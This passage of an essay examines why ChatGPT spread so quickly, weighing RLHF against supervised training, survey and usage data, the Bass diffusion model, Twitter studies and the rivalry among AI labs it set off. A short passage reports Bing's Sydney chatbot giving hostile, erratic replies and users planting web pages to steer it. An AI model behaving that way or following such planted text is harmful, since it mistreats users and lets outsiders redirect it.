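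Text-davinci-003 came out only days before ChatGPT, so the model that developers had been using for months was the supervised one, trained without RLHF. We can't tell from that model's failure to attract the public whether RLHF was important, because the model was also never free to everyone in a chat window.

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which became known by its internal name, Sydney, was soon notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka took this as evidence for his side. He believed Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable". Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the same argument in *What just happened?* (2026).

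Habryka acknowledged that his account of how Microsoft trained Sydney came from guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to steer it by planting pages for it to find. ChatGPT did not have this weakness at launch. The episode shows that a powerful chatbot that behaves badly can embarrass its maker, but it is weak evidence that only RLHF could have fixed the behavior.

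Ngo also cites the InstructGPT experiment, through OpenAI's blog post *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. He adds that the losing 175-billion-parameter model had been through supervised fine-tuning, but it was plain GPT-3. Had he been right, RLHF would have beaten imitation despite a hundredfold disadvantage in size, which would have seriously weakened Christiano's argument. The researcher Beth Barnes separately suggested that the result was probably exaggerated because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on its labellers' preferences. Ngo first wrote that this did not change his point much, then conceded in the comments that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

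Ngo's evidence about ChatGPT's origins is more useful. A member of the ChatGPT team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that answered questions by browsing the internet, already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF. Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. Hassabis had expected RLHF to be too simple to work, but concluded afterwards that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". However, he was comparing RLHF with "raw networks", which Christiano would agree made poor assistants. Christiano's alternative to RLHF was a network trained on good dialogues.

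Christiano himself said in the exchange that supervised fine-tuning was worse. He and his critics disagree about how much a somewhat worse chatbot would have dampened the public's enthusiasm. The 73% result measures which answer contractors chose when they saw two side by side. Few people who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 were comparing it side by side with another assistant. Many were comparing it with a search engine, or with nothing at all, and might have been almost as impressed by a supervised version.

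Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters, is some evidence for Christiano's view. It impressed many users, apparently helped by training on role-play dialogue, but commenters could not rule out that its makers had also used RLHF.

Some form of training to follow instructions was probably essential to ChatGPT's appeal. A chatbot that responded to a request for a story by listing more writing exercises would not have kept its users for long. RLHF improved the answers further, but nobody has shown that the public would have ignored a version without it.

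### Why people say they use chatbots

Researchers often study why people adopt a technology by asking them. Many use the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis and colleagues set out in 1989. It predicts that people will intend to use a system if they expect it to be useful and easy to use. Later versions add social influence, meaning what friends, colleagues or bosses think of the system. In a typical study, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "using this would make me more productive", and the researchers calculate how closely these ratings track people's intention to use the system.

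*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) cites recent work that applied the model to AI and found that people who thought generative AI useful and manageable were more likely to make it part of their daily routine. This fits the view that the product explains the spread, but it is a weak test because such studies often survey people who have already adopted the technology. Those people may think it useful and easy because they have used it regularly, and the samples leave out people who tried it once and gave up.

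Savoldi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by including people who did not use chatbots. They surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025, and 373 of them had not used a generative AI chatbot in the previous year. The differences between groups were large:

| Group | Share who had used a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 92% |
| Aged 65 and over | 61% |
| University graduates | 85% |
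| Non-graduates | 71% |
| Men | 87% |
| Women | 75% |

These percentages come from the researchers' counts of users and non-users in each group. They are not estimates for Italy as a whole, because people chose to take part after seeing the survey on social media, in messaging apps or in the press, and more than two thirds were graduates. Such a sample probably overrepresents chatbot users in every group.

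Even so, the survey counts against the idea that ChatGPT requires no skill. Savoldi and colleagues report that 40% cited a lack of competence as a key obstacle to using chatbots, and that people less familiar with technology in general were less likely to have adopted them. A free web page with a text box is easy for someone who already writes emails and searches the internet all day, but may still intimidate someone who doesn't.

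Among people who used chatbots, training in AI was the best predictor of using them to create content, learn or come up with ideas. Using them to look things up or chat for company did not depend on how competent people were. This fits a more modest version of the product explanation. Getting the most out of a chatbot took some learning, but almost any user could get something out of it the first time they tried it, and that may be all that rapid adoption requires.

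### What people do with ChatGPT

Usage records don't depend on people remembering and accurately reporting what they did. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), the economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of conversations from personal accounts. Nearly 80% involved practical guidance (such as tutoring and how-to advice), looking for information, or writing. Writing was the most common use at work. Programming and conversations about feelings and relationships each made up only a small share.

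The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. Work use also grew, but more slowly. If employers had been the main cause of ChatGPT's growth, work use would probably have grown faster than personal use. Most people were apparently using it by choice, for small everyday problems.

The range of uses helps to explain why so many different people kept returning to ChatGPT, but it explains less well why they first tried it. By 2025 ChatGPT was much more capable than at its launch and had gained web search and other features. People who tried it in December 2022 out of curiosity, to make it write silly poems, might have become regular users only once it could help them with something else.

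## The view that imitation and publicity explain the spread

People cannot find a product useful until they have heard of it and tried it. When ChatGPT appeared, few people outside the technology industry were looking for a chatbot, and OpenAI had not marketed one to them. According to the imitation view, people tried ChatGPT because friends, colleagues and strangers online were showing off what it had written for them, and because journalists kept presenting it as important. New users then shared more examples.

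Someone who holds this view can accept that ChatGPT was a good product, but thinks that without the screenshots and headlines, the same chatbot might have taken years to become popular. If the product itself explained the speed of the spread, ChatGPT would have grown almost as fast had each person come across it privately.

### Rogers's five attributes

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the American sociologist Everett Rogers set out the standard theory of how new things spread. He sorted people by how early they take something up, into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. He also identified five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads. The Open University's teaching materials list these as its advantage over what it replaces, its compatibility with people's experience and values, how easy it is to understand, whether people can try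 it before committing, and how easily they can see others benefiting from it.

ChatGPT did well on all five. Its advantage was greatest where the alternative was slow, such as when a student was stuck on a problem at midnight with nobody to ask. It suited people who already spent their days typing messages and searches. It was easy to use, and anyone who disliked it could close the page and lose nothing.

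ChatGPT's benefits were also unusually visible. A user could post a screenshot of both the question and the answer, whereas someone who is good with spreadsheets has little to show strangers. Anyone who saw the screenshot learned what the chatbot could do and what to type to get a similar result. Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022), in *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, collected tweets about ChatGPT from 5 to 7 December 2022 and noticed that many included images such as screenshots.

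Of the five attributes, only visibility clearly supports the imitation view, since the others are reasons to like the product itself. But Rogers also gave examples of good products that failed to spread. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retells his story of the keyboard that August Dvorak invented in 1932. It was supposed to be easier and faster to type on than QWERTY, but hardly anybody switched.

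### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass turned this kind of theory into an equation. His paper, which the journal printed under the garbled title *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), tested it on the sales of eleven consumer durables, meaning long-lasting household goods. The equation is:

Rate of new adoption = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of the eventual market that has already adopted the product, and 1 − F is the share that has not. Outside sources such as advertising and news have a constant influence, p, on each remaining person. Existing adopters also have an influence, qF, which grows as their number grows.

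*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on marketing research, gives average values of between 0.0007 and 0.03 for p and between 0.38 and 0.53 for q, measuring time in years. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, adoption goes like this:

| Share that has adopted | Pull on each remaining person, per year | New adopters per year, as a share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 3.0% |
| 20% | 0.106 | 8.5% |
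| 46% | 0.205 | 11.1% |
| 80% | 0.334 | 6.7% |

Adoption speeds up at first because each new adopter adds to the pull on everyone else. It later slows because few people are left to join. The fastest point comes when F equals (q − p)/2q, which is 46% here. Langrené and colleagues give a formula for when that happens:

Time of peak = ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(0.38/0.03) / 0.41 = 6.2 years

Even this is quick, because 0.03 is at the top of the range for p. According to the marketing notes, sales in developed countries take an average of 16 years to peak. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a textbook chapter, fits the equation to iPhone sales up to early 2016 and estimates a peak about nine years after launch.

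Both p and q would have to be about twelve times larger, or 0.36 and 4.56, to move the peak from six years to six months. ChatGPT's early growth seems to require an even larger q. When adopters are still few and most new ones are imitating others, their number doubles about every 0.69/q years, or nearly two years for a q of 0.38. ChatGPT's users doubled roughly every 9 to 12 days in the first two months, depending on the estimate. Growth that fast would require a q of between 22 and 29.

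A q as high as 22 cannot have lasted unless the market was much smaller than the number of people online. If all of those people, roughly five billion, had been potential users, a q of 22 would have meant that half of them joined by the end of April 2023.

Publicity alone could have produced the same two-month total with a much more ordinary parameter value. If nobody imitated anybody and news drew users from the same five billion people at a steady rate, reaching 30 million users by 31 January would require a p of about 0.035, barely above the value in the table. Reaching 100 million would require a p of about 0.12.

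Steady publicity does not match the figures for ChatGPT's first week. It would have brought in about 2.4 million people in five days on the lower estimate and 8 million on the higher one, but OpenAI announced only one million. If coverage instead grew during December and January, news alone could account for both the slow start and the later total.

For this reason, early user numbers cannot separate p from q. More users meant more screenshots, but also a bigger story for journalists, so imitation and publicity probably grew together. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, also call for at least four observations to estimate p, q and the size of the market. ChatGPT's first two months have only two, which probably count different things.

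Better records would solve only part of the problem. In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved that when imitation dominates, adoption data alone cannot reliably predict the eventual number of adopters until about two-thirds of the way to the peak. Growth looks much the same in a small market as in a large one until the small market begins to run out of people. They found the rate of imitation far easier to estimate. Their model holds p and q fixed and assumes that the analyst sees every adoption as it happens.

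These limits affect real forecasts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted the Bass equation to the early spread of household solar panels, and the equation's forecasts were wrong by 47% on average. A model of households' individual decisions was wrong by 16%. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) adds that early data come entirely from innovators and early adopters, so they may be useless for predicting the rest of the curve if later adopters behave differently.

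### Mistaking other things for imitation

Researchers have mistaken publicity for imitation before. *Medical Innovation*, a study by the sociologists Coleman, Katz and Menzel, examined how the antibiotic tetracycline spread among doctors, and it became a standard example of people copying their colleagues. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) reanalyzed the data and added information on how heavily drug companies had advertised. The evidence of imitation disappeared once the analysis accounted for this advertising.

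Other studies have found imitation even after such checks. Iyengar et al. (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, followed the spread of a new product through a social network while its maker was also marketing it. Contact with earlier adopters still made people more likely to adopt the product, and the effect was larger when those adopters used it more. If the same is true of chatbots, a colleague who uses ChatGPT every day should be more persuasive than one who tried it once.

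An S-shaped curve doesn't prove imitation either. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2003), in *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion*, point out that it can also arise because some people are more willing than others to try new things. Some may wait for a chatbot to become more accurate, for example, and join when it does, whatever their friends are doing. The study still found some support for imitation, since the ratio of q to p was higher for products with competing standards, where buyers have good reason to see what others choose.

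People may also use ChatGPT more because of their own experience with it. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) models someone with a question who must choose between ChatGPT and a search engine without knowing how useful ChatGPT will be. People start with a guess based on what they know and update it as they learn more. Good experiences would lead them to choose ChatGPT more often, so use could grow steadily even if nobody copied anybody. This process explains repeat use better than it explains why millions of people first opened the site.

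### What Twitter users said

After removing retweets and duplicates, Haque and colleagues had 10,732 tweets in English, which give an early picture of who was spreading the word about ChatGPT. The largest groups among the people posting were software workers, academics and students, followed by a wide mix that included investors, journalists and artists. Only 2% of users had a verified account.

The enthusiasm therefore did not come only from celebrities, though one famous user may reach more people than thousands of others. Retweet data would have helped show whose posts spread furthest. The researchers treated everyone who mentioned ChatGPT as an early adopter, but some of them may never have used it.

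*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader dataset of 3.8 million tweets, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between the launch and 1 February 2023. One of OpenAI's own models classified the attitude of each tweet and inferred users' countries and occupations from their profiles. In a manual check, it classified attitudes correctly 87% of the time. It could identify an occupation for slightly under a third of users.

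About half of the tweets were neutral, 31% were positive and the rest were negative. Computer programmers wrote 14% of the tweets, more than any other occupation, and 26% of the tweets came from the United States. People in jobs that need more programming skill tended to join the conversation earlier, while those in jobs that need more writing skill joined later and were less likely to be positive.

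Users in more individualistic countries joined the conversation sooner but were more negative. The conversation became more critical over time, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to more sceptical people joining, not to early enthusiasts changing their minds.

They support this conclusion with a regression in which users who joined later were less positive on average. That alone does not rule out a general change of mood, because if everyone had become gloomier in January, people who joined then would also look gloomier than people who had been posting since December. Still, the differences between occupations make it likely that newcomers account for at least part of the change.

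The order in which people joined fits Rogers's theory that a technically confident minority adopts a new technology first and others follow. It also fits the product view, because programmers could immediately use ChatGPT to write and debug code. The study also measures adoption only indirectly, by a person's first tweet about ChatGPT, which they might have posted weeks after first using it or without ever using it.

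Sceptics could also publicise ChatGPT. On 10 December a user announced that they had published a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors responded angrily, and so told their followers what the chatbot could do.

But visibility alone was not enough. Pictures from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E were at least as easy to share as screenshots of text, yet people discussed DALL-E much less than ChatGPT. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest this was partly because far more jobs involve writing than making pictures. If they are right, people shared examples of ChatGPT's work because the examples were relevant to them, and imitation amplified an interest that the product had created.

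### The part played by the news

Rauchfleisch and colleagues describe the launch as a "carefully staged" media event. That seems inconsistent with how quiet the launch was, even inside OpenAI, and how few users the staff expected. Publicity more likely followed the first wave of users and then helped bring in later ones.

The timing of the tweets supports that order. About a fifth of the users in the sample joined the conversation in the first 12 days. Activity fell in mid-December and stayed lower until the new year, then rose in January after news of Microsoft's interest in investing and of a paid version of ChatGPT. People were evidently responding to business news as well as to each other's screenshots. The end of the holidays may also have contributed to the January rise.

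ChatGPT's growth was itself a news story. By the end of December 2022, Haque and colleagues had compared the five days ChatGPT took to reach a million users with about 75 for Instagram, 300 for Facebook and 1,200 for Netflix. A reader with no opinion about language models can still want to see what a million other people are using. In the Bass model, such a reader's adoption counts partly toward p, because the news prompted it, and partly toward q, because the news was about other users.

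Counting news articles would not show how much publicity mattered, because journalists write about things that are already popular. Coverage would rise with the number of users even if it persuaded nobody. A useful study would need coverage that varied for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's popularity, such as a big political story that displaced news about ChatGPT for a week.

### Students

Imitation should be especially strong among students, who live close together and often do the same assignments. For *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. They weighted the answers of 634 students to match the mix of subjects at the college.

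Fewer than 10% of the students had used generative AI for academic work before the spring term of 2023. That share rose to about 39% by the end of that year and more than 80% by the end of 2024. These dates rely on students' memories, but they suggest that coursework at Middlebury contributed little to ChatGPT's rapid growth in its first two months.

Students at some universities adopted ChatGPT faster. Contractor and Reyes cite a Swedish survey in which 63% of students had used it by spring 2023, though the survey did not ask only about academic work.

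The Middlebury figures are a rough test of the Bass model. Of the students who had not started by the beginning of 2023, about a third started that year. Of those who still had not started by the beginning of 2024, about 70% started that year. A large q would produce this rise, because holdouts are surrounded by more and more users. Contractor and Reyes point out that the tools were also improving, which would have the same effect.

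On average, the students guessed that 65% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, close to the true figure of about 62%. Groups that used AI more also gave higher estimates. They may have been following the people around them or assuming that other students behaved as they did.

Some students complained that when a teacher bans AI, those who obey fall behind those who secretly use it. A student who obeys might then copy the rule-breakers and start using ChatGPT to avoid a disadvantage, without being impressed by it.

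Secrecy also makes imitation harder. In interviews for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), computing students at seven North American universities said they felt ashamed to use AI in front of their peers. There were only 17 interviews, but they show that a chatbot may be less visible in a classroom than on Twitter. Colleagues' influence on working programmers varied widely. *Navigating the Complexity of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2023) sorted engineers' accounts of this influence into four levels, from none to high.

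A drop in students' use of AI when term ends would fit either view, because students who go home for the holidays leave behind both their assignments and their classmates. If use does drop then, coursework is probably one reason students use AI, since those at Middlebury said they turned to it to save time when work piled up and deadlines approached.

### Novelty and talking to a machine

Some of the first users just wanted to play. Haque and colleagues found nine topics in the early tweets, and one was entertainment and creativity, whose most typical words included "poem", "joke", "funny" and "movie". A poem about a friend's cat has little practical value but is fun to share, and such examples could have brought in people who saw no use for ChatGPT in their work.

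Novelty explains why people first tried ChatGPT better than why they kept using it. Lilien and colleagues note that when p is larger than q, the number of new adopters is highest at the start and then falls, as with ticket sales for a blockbuster film. But ChatGPT's audience grew for years after its launch. If curiosity had been the main attraction, people should have stopped using it once the novelty wore off.

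People also tend to treat a program that talks as if it were a person. One programmer in the early tweets called ChatGPT a "chatty lady" while praising the code it had written. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements into questions, and was disturbed to find that some users confided in it.

ELIZA's history is evidence against giving this tendency much of the credit for ChatGPT's spread. Earlier chatbots, including Meta's BlenderBot, could also seem like someone to talk to, but none spread like ChatGPT. The tendency may have made ChatGPT more fun to try and its answers more exciting to share. It is less likely to have kept most people coming back, since only a small fraction of later conversations were about feelings and relationships.

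### How to tell imitation from usefulness

The best evidence would come from people who had equal access to a chatbot but different chances of hearing about it. Middlebury College accidentally created one such case when it gave every student free access to Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on OpenAI's models. Only 10% of students knew about it. Among students who used AI, about 8% used Copilot and 88% used the free version of ChatGPT.

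Access to a capable product was not enough when few people had heard of it. The case is weaker evidence for imitation than for publicity, because students could have learned about ChatGPT from the news. ChatGPT had also arrived first, and students who were happy with it had little reason to look for an alternative.

The same survey has evidence for the product view. About 87% of students in the natural sciences used AI, compared with 54% of those in literature. They attended the same small college and could read the same news, so much of the difference probably came from how well AI suited their work. But students also spend time with others in their own subject, so a physics student would have seen more classmates using it.

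Researchers could distinguish between these explanations at colleges that assign roommates at random. They would compare students who take the same subject and have the same access, some of whom live with an early user. If the students living with early users started sooner, imitation would be the natural explanation. If only the subject affected when students started, the product view would look stronger.

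## How the launch changed competition between AI companies

In the autumn of 2022, Google was testing its chatbot LaMDA in private, its laboratory DeepMind had decided against releasing its own chatbot, Sparrow, and Anthropic, a company started by former OpenAI staff, was holding back its chatbot Claude. Tens of millions of people then started using ChatGPT. By the end of March 2023, Google and Anthropic had each released a chatbot, and Microsoft had added one to its search engine.

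### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did

OpenAI had two related projects in 2022. Some employees were building a "super-assistant" on the company's best models, while John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface, according to a June 2026 Reuters article that Inside Retail republished. Managers considered launching the assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, the company's next large model. Then, in mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours about Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Reuters based this account on four unnamed sources.

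The rumour was partly true. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022, and later said it had held it back to do safety research, but it was apparently not about to release it. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Sebastian Mallaby's Demis Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, describes OpenAI as reacting hastily to a "false rumor" of an imminent launch. Claude did not come out until March 2023, which supports that description, although Anthropic could have changed its plans after seeing ChatGPT.

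OpenAI's staff gave a different explanation. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes in February 2023 that nobody there had been "that enamored" of the chatbot. According to the Forbes passage, which Willison quotes, Altman and his colleagues shelved it in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November because those tools had not caught on inside the company and products such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator backed by Stability AI, had set off a boom. The passage does not mention Anthropic. According to Willison's summary of the New York Times story from the same month, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly so that other companies would not upstage it.

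These accounts can all be true. Disappointment with the specialised tools would explain why OpenAI went back to a general chatbot, and the rumour would explain the two-week deadline. All the accounts mention pressure from outside the company, so competition probably influenced the timing. Anthropic's role is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from unnamed insiders and Mallaby's reporting.

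OpenAI wanted to release ChatGPT before a competitor released a similar product, but it did not expect ChatGPT to matter much. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the company worried it would be a dud. OpenAI had prepared enough servers for 100,000 users, according to Phillips (2026), in *DeepMind CEO Called It Wartime When ChatGPT Hit 100 Million Users*.

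Karen Hao, a journalist then writing a book about OpenAI, focused more on the launch's effects inside the company. In a November 2023 interview with Tech Policy Press, she said OpenAI had always had drama, but the stakes were lower before ChatGPT. That month, the board had fired Altman, then taken him back within days. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired him, later testified that one reason was his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release. If her testimony is right, the directors had no chance to consider beforehand how rivals might respond.

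### The email of 1 October 2022

Two months before ChatGPT's launch, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public through *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

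Altman's email was about OpenAI's open-source strategy, and it described a model that anyone could download. ChatGPT was a different product that ran on OpenAI's own machines, and users could not copy its model. The email is therefore poor evidence of why Altman launched a chatbot in November, though people sometimes read it as the plan behind ChatGPT. It is good evidence of how he thought about rivals that autumn.

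Other messages from the lawsuit show his colleagues thinking along similar lines, though they did not all agree. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes texts from 2022 in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained that its open-source work was not going far enough to "really hurt" Stability AI. Mira Murati wanted to reach more developers, partly to keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing a model out within weeks just because Stability was about to release a similar one.

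OpenAI's leaders also discussed limiting rivals' funding. Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, had co-founded a competing laboratory called Inflection, and Sutskever felt betrayed. In October 2022 Altman wrote that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to fund competitors. Brockman planned to ask one potential investor, Patrick Collison, to agree to such a condition.

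Altman reasoned in the email that a free model would leave a newcomer with little to sell. ChatGPT was also free, but it gave investors and rival companies a reason to spend more because it revealed an audience few had known existed.

### How rivals responded

Google's managers declared a "code red", an internal emergency, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*. The main events of the following year were these:

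| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Microsoft announces a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion |
| 1 February | OpenAI announces ChatGPT Plus, a paid version at $20 a month |
| 6 February | Google announces its chatbot Bard and opens it to selected testers |
| 7 February | Microsoft previews a new version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot |
| February | Meta releases LLaMA, a language model, to researchers |
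| March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, Google opens Bard to the public, Anthropic releases Claude, and the Chinese search company Baidu presents Ernie Bot |
| April | Google merges its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind |
| July | Meta releases Llama 2, which most businesses can use free of charge; Musk announces his own AI company, xAI |
| December | Google announces Gemini, the first major model from the merged laboratory |

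The three announcements in early February came within a week of one another. KubeDojo's *The Product Shock* notes that Google built Bard on LaMDA, while Microsoft used a newer OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly enjoyed the moment and talked about making Google dance. Rosa Del Mar's *Race Dynamics And Safety Coordination Failure* (2026), a digest of an interview with Mallaby, reports that he thinks such remarks made the contest more hostile.

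Google's response was the most drastic. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain and DeepMind. At a talk in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said the merger looked risky because Google Brain was in California and DeepMind was in London, eight time zones away, and the two teams had competed and disliked each other. According to Phillips, Hassabis, who took charge of the new laboratory, cut back on speculative research, moved people towards engineering and stopped publishing important work that competitors could copy. One DeepMind researcher thought the company had probably needed to come second for a while, because "there's nothing like public humiliation for galvanizing action".

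Anthropic's response is harder to interpret. It already had a chatbot, and might have released it in early 2023 even if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT. Helen Toner, another of the OpenAI directors who fired Altman, co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for waiting until another company had released something similar. On that reading, Anthropic showed restraint in 2022 and no longer had a reason to wait once ChatGPT was out.

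Meta fits the pattern least well. It had released BlenderBot and Galactica to the public before ChatGPT, so it did not need OpenAI's example to start releasing language models. It had also let other people download and build on some of its earlier models, so its 2023 releases continued an existing practice.

In March 2023, at around the time he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of giant AI models. The Verge's notes on the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, record that OpenAI's lawyer asked him why he had not disclosed the new company, and that Musk replied that the document was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of signatures.

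*ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’* (Gordon, 2023) reported in January 2023 that OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, but that people there had soon found ways to use it. Chinese companies therefore had an eager local audience and no official competition from OpenAI. Quartz describes China's technology giants as rushing to build their own chatbots.

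The strongest sign that ChatGPT changed companies' behaviour is that Google and Anthropic released technology they already had. Google's LaMDA and Anthropic's Claude both existed before ChatGPT, so a scientific advance in early 2023 doesn't explain why the two companies launched chatbots around the same time. They had become more willing to release them, and ChatGPT's popularity is the obvious reason.

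### Investment before and after

Microsoft's investments in OpenAI seem to show a sharp break:

| Date | Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion, not announced at the time |
| Early 2023 | $10 billion |

The last investment was more than three times as large as the first two combined, but OpenAI and Microsoft had started negotiating it in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. On 24 August that year, Bill Gates hosted a dinner at his house, where Altman showed Nadella and senior Microsoft researchers a chatbot running on GPT-4. This account of the dinner comes from a draft of a book Nadella was writing with a co-author. Heath found the draft among the evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

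Microsoft was already pushing OpenAI to make money. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft's board approved $2 billion for the first investment but chose to invest only half, hoping that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". In June 2021 Microsoft released GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology. It later told Altman that OpenAI would need $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion. Musk's lawyers had a reason to select evidence of commercial pressure, since they wanted to show that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. However, the sums and dates do not depend on their interpretation.

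The $10 billion was not simply a reaction to ChatGPT's success, but ChatGPT may still have changed the terms of the deal and how quickly the two sides closed it. The same filing describes Nadella urging Altman to release a paid version and repeatedly checking on progress.

Google's spending is even harder to link to the launch. It made $91.45 billion in capital investments in 2025 and expected to make $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, according to Phillips. By then its cloud computing revenue was growing at 48% a year, which would have justified a lot of construction regardless of what started the boom. Spending three years after the launch shows that the competition lasted and grew, but not when it began.

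### Did the race begin in 2022 or in 2015?

In a passage that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby argues that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". According to Rosa Del Mar, DeepMind and Anthropic had been reluctant to release chatbots that might produce abusive or invented text. A company lost little by waiting while its rivals also waited, but once ChatGPT had an audience, every month of delay let OpenAI gain more users. OpenAI's rivals regarded the launch as opportunistic and unfair.

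When Mallaby visited Hassabis at the end of April 2023, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby placed this conversation right after ChatGPT's launch, but it happened five months later, after Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and challenged Google's search business. Hassabis named both companies, so he was probably reacting to their alliance as much as to ChatGPT's popularity.

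The remark does show a change of attitude. Mallaby describes DeepMind as "super chill" about OpenAI in 2015 and 2016, when DeepMind was well ahead, and says it was not really worried until ChatGPT. But in 2020, GPT-3 had already made Hassabis reconsider his doubts that language models could lead to general intelligence.

Some caution remained after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI could demonstrate GPT-4 in August 2022 but released it only in March 2023, the month it had been considering before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT's success therefore does not seem to have brought the release forward. However, McCauley testified that Altman had failed to tell OpenAI's board about a GPT-4 test in India that went ahead without review by the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, saw the releases of 2023 as "a race to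 the bottom" in which companies released products before anyone fully understood them.

There is also plenty of evidence of rivalry before 2022. Mallaby himself calls OpenAI, founded in 2015, DeepMind's "first rival". Hassabis had hoped that a single group of elite scientists would build AGI and make it safe before releasing it. Rosa Del Mar reports Mallaby's view that this became implausible as soon as OpenAI existed. In an early email that OpenAI has published, the writer warns that DeepMind's chance of success is rising every year, that it is better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and that OpenAI needs a "high sense of urgency". In another email, which Fortune (2024) quotes, Musk told the company, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

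These messages fit the strict meaning of a race to AGI better than much of what happened in early 2023. Their writers feared that someone else would build AGI first, whereas Microsoft put a chatbot in Bing to win customers from Google, and Google released Bard to keep them.

The older fear that someone would gain sole control of AGI persisted. In February 2023, when Musk was attacking OpenAI in public, Altman defended its record in an email to him, writing that OpenAI had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI". OpenAI, at least, was racing to build AGI while also competing for customers, and its success with customers paid for its work on AGI.

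If the race began when companies started competing for the public, its immediate cause was ChatGPT's success with consumers, which OpenAI had not expected. Books about superintelligence cannot explain that success, because they don't explain why so many people wanted help with everyday tasks such as writing emails. But if the race began when OpenAI set out to rival DeepMind, ChatGPT mainly made it visible to everyone else and drew in more money and more companies.

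The evidence is consistent with a race that a few laboratories had been running since 2015 and that grew much larger after November 2022. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's warnings may have played an indirect role even in the later period, because ChatGPT came from OpenAI, a company that the earlier rivalry had produced.

The decision to launch ChatGPT in November 2022 may have brought the release forward by only a few months. If Altman had not heard the rumour, OpenAI might have introduced its assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, a much stronger model, and alarmed Google just as badly. But that plan was never firm, and Brockman's account suggests the company had lost interest in releasing any general chatbot. If so, someone else might have released the first popular one.

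## The view that the warnings helped to found DeepMind and OpenAI

On 3 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, Altman wrote on Twitter that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He wrote that Yudkowsky had got many of "us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

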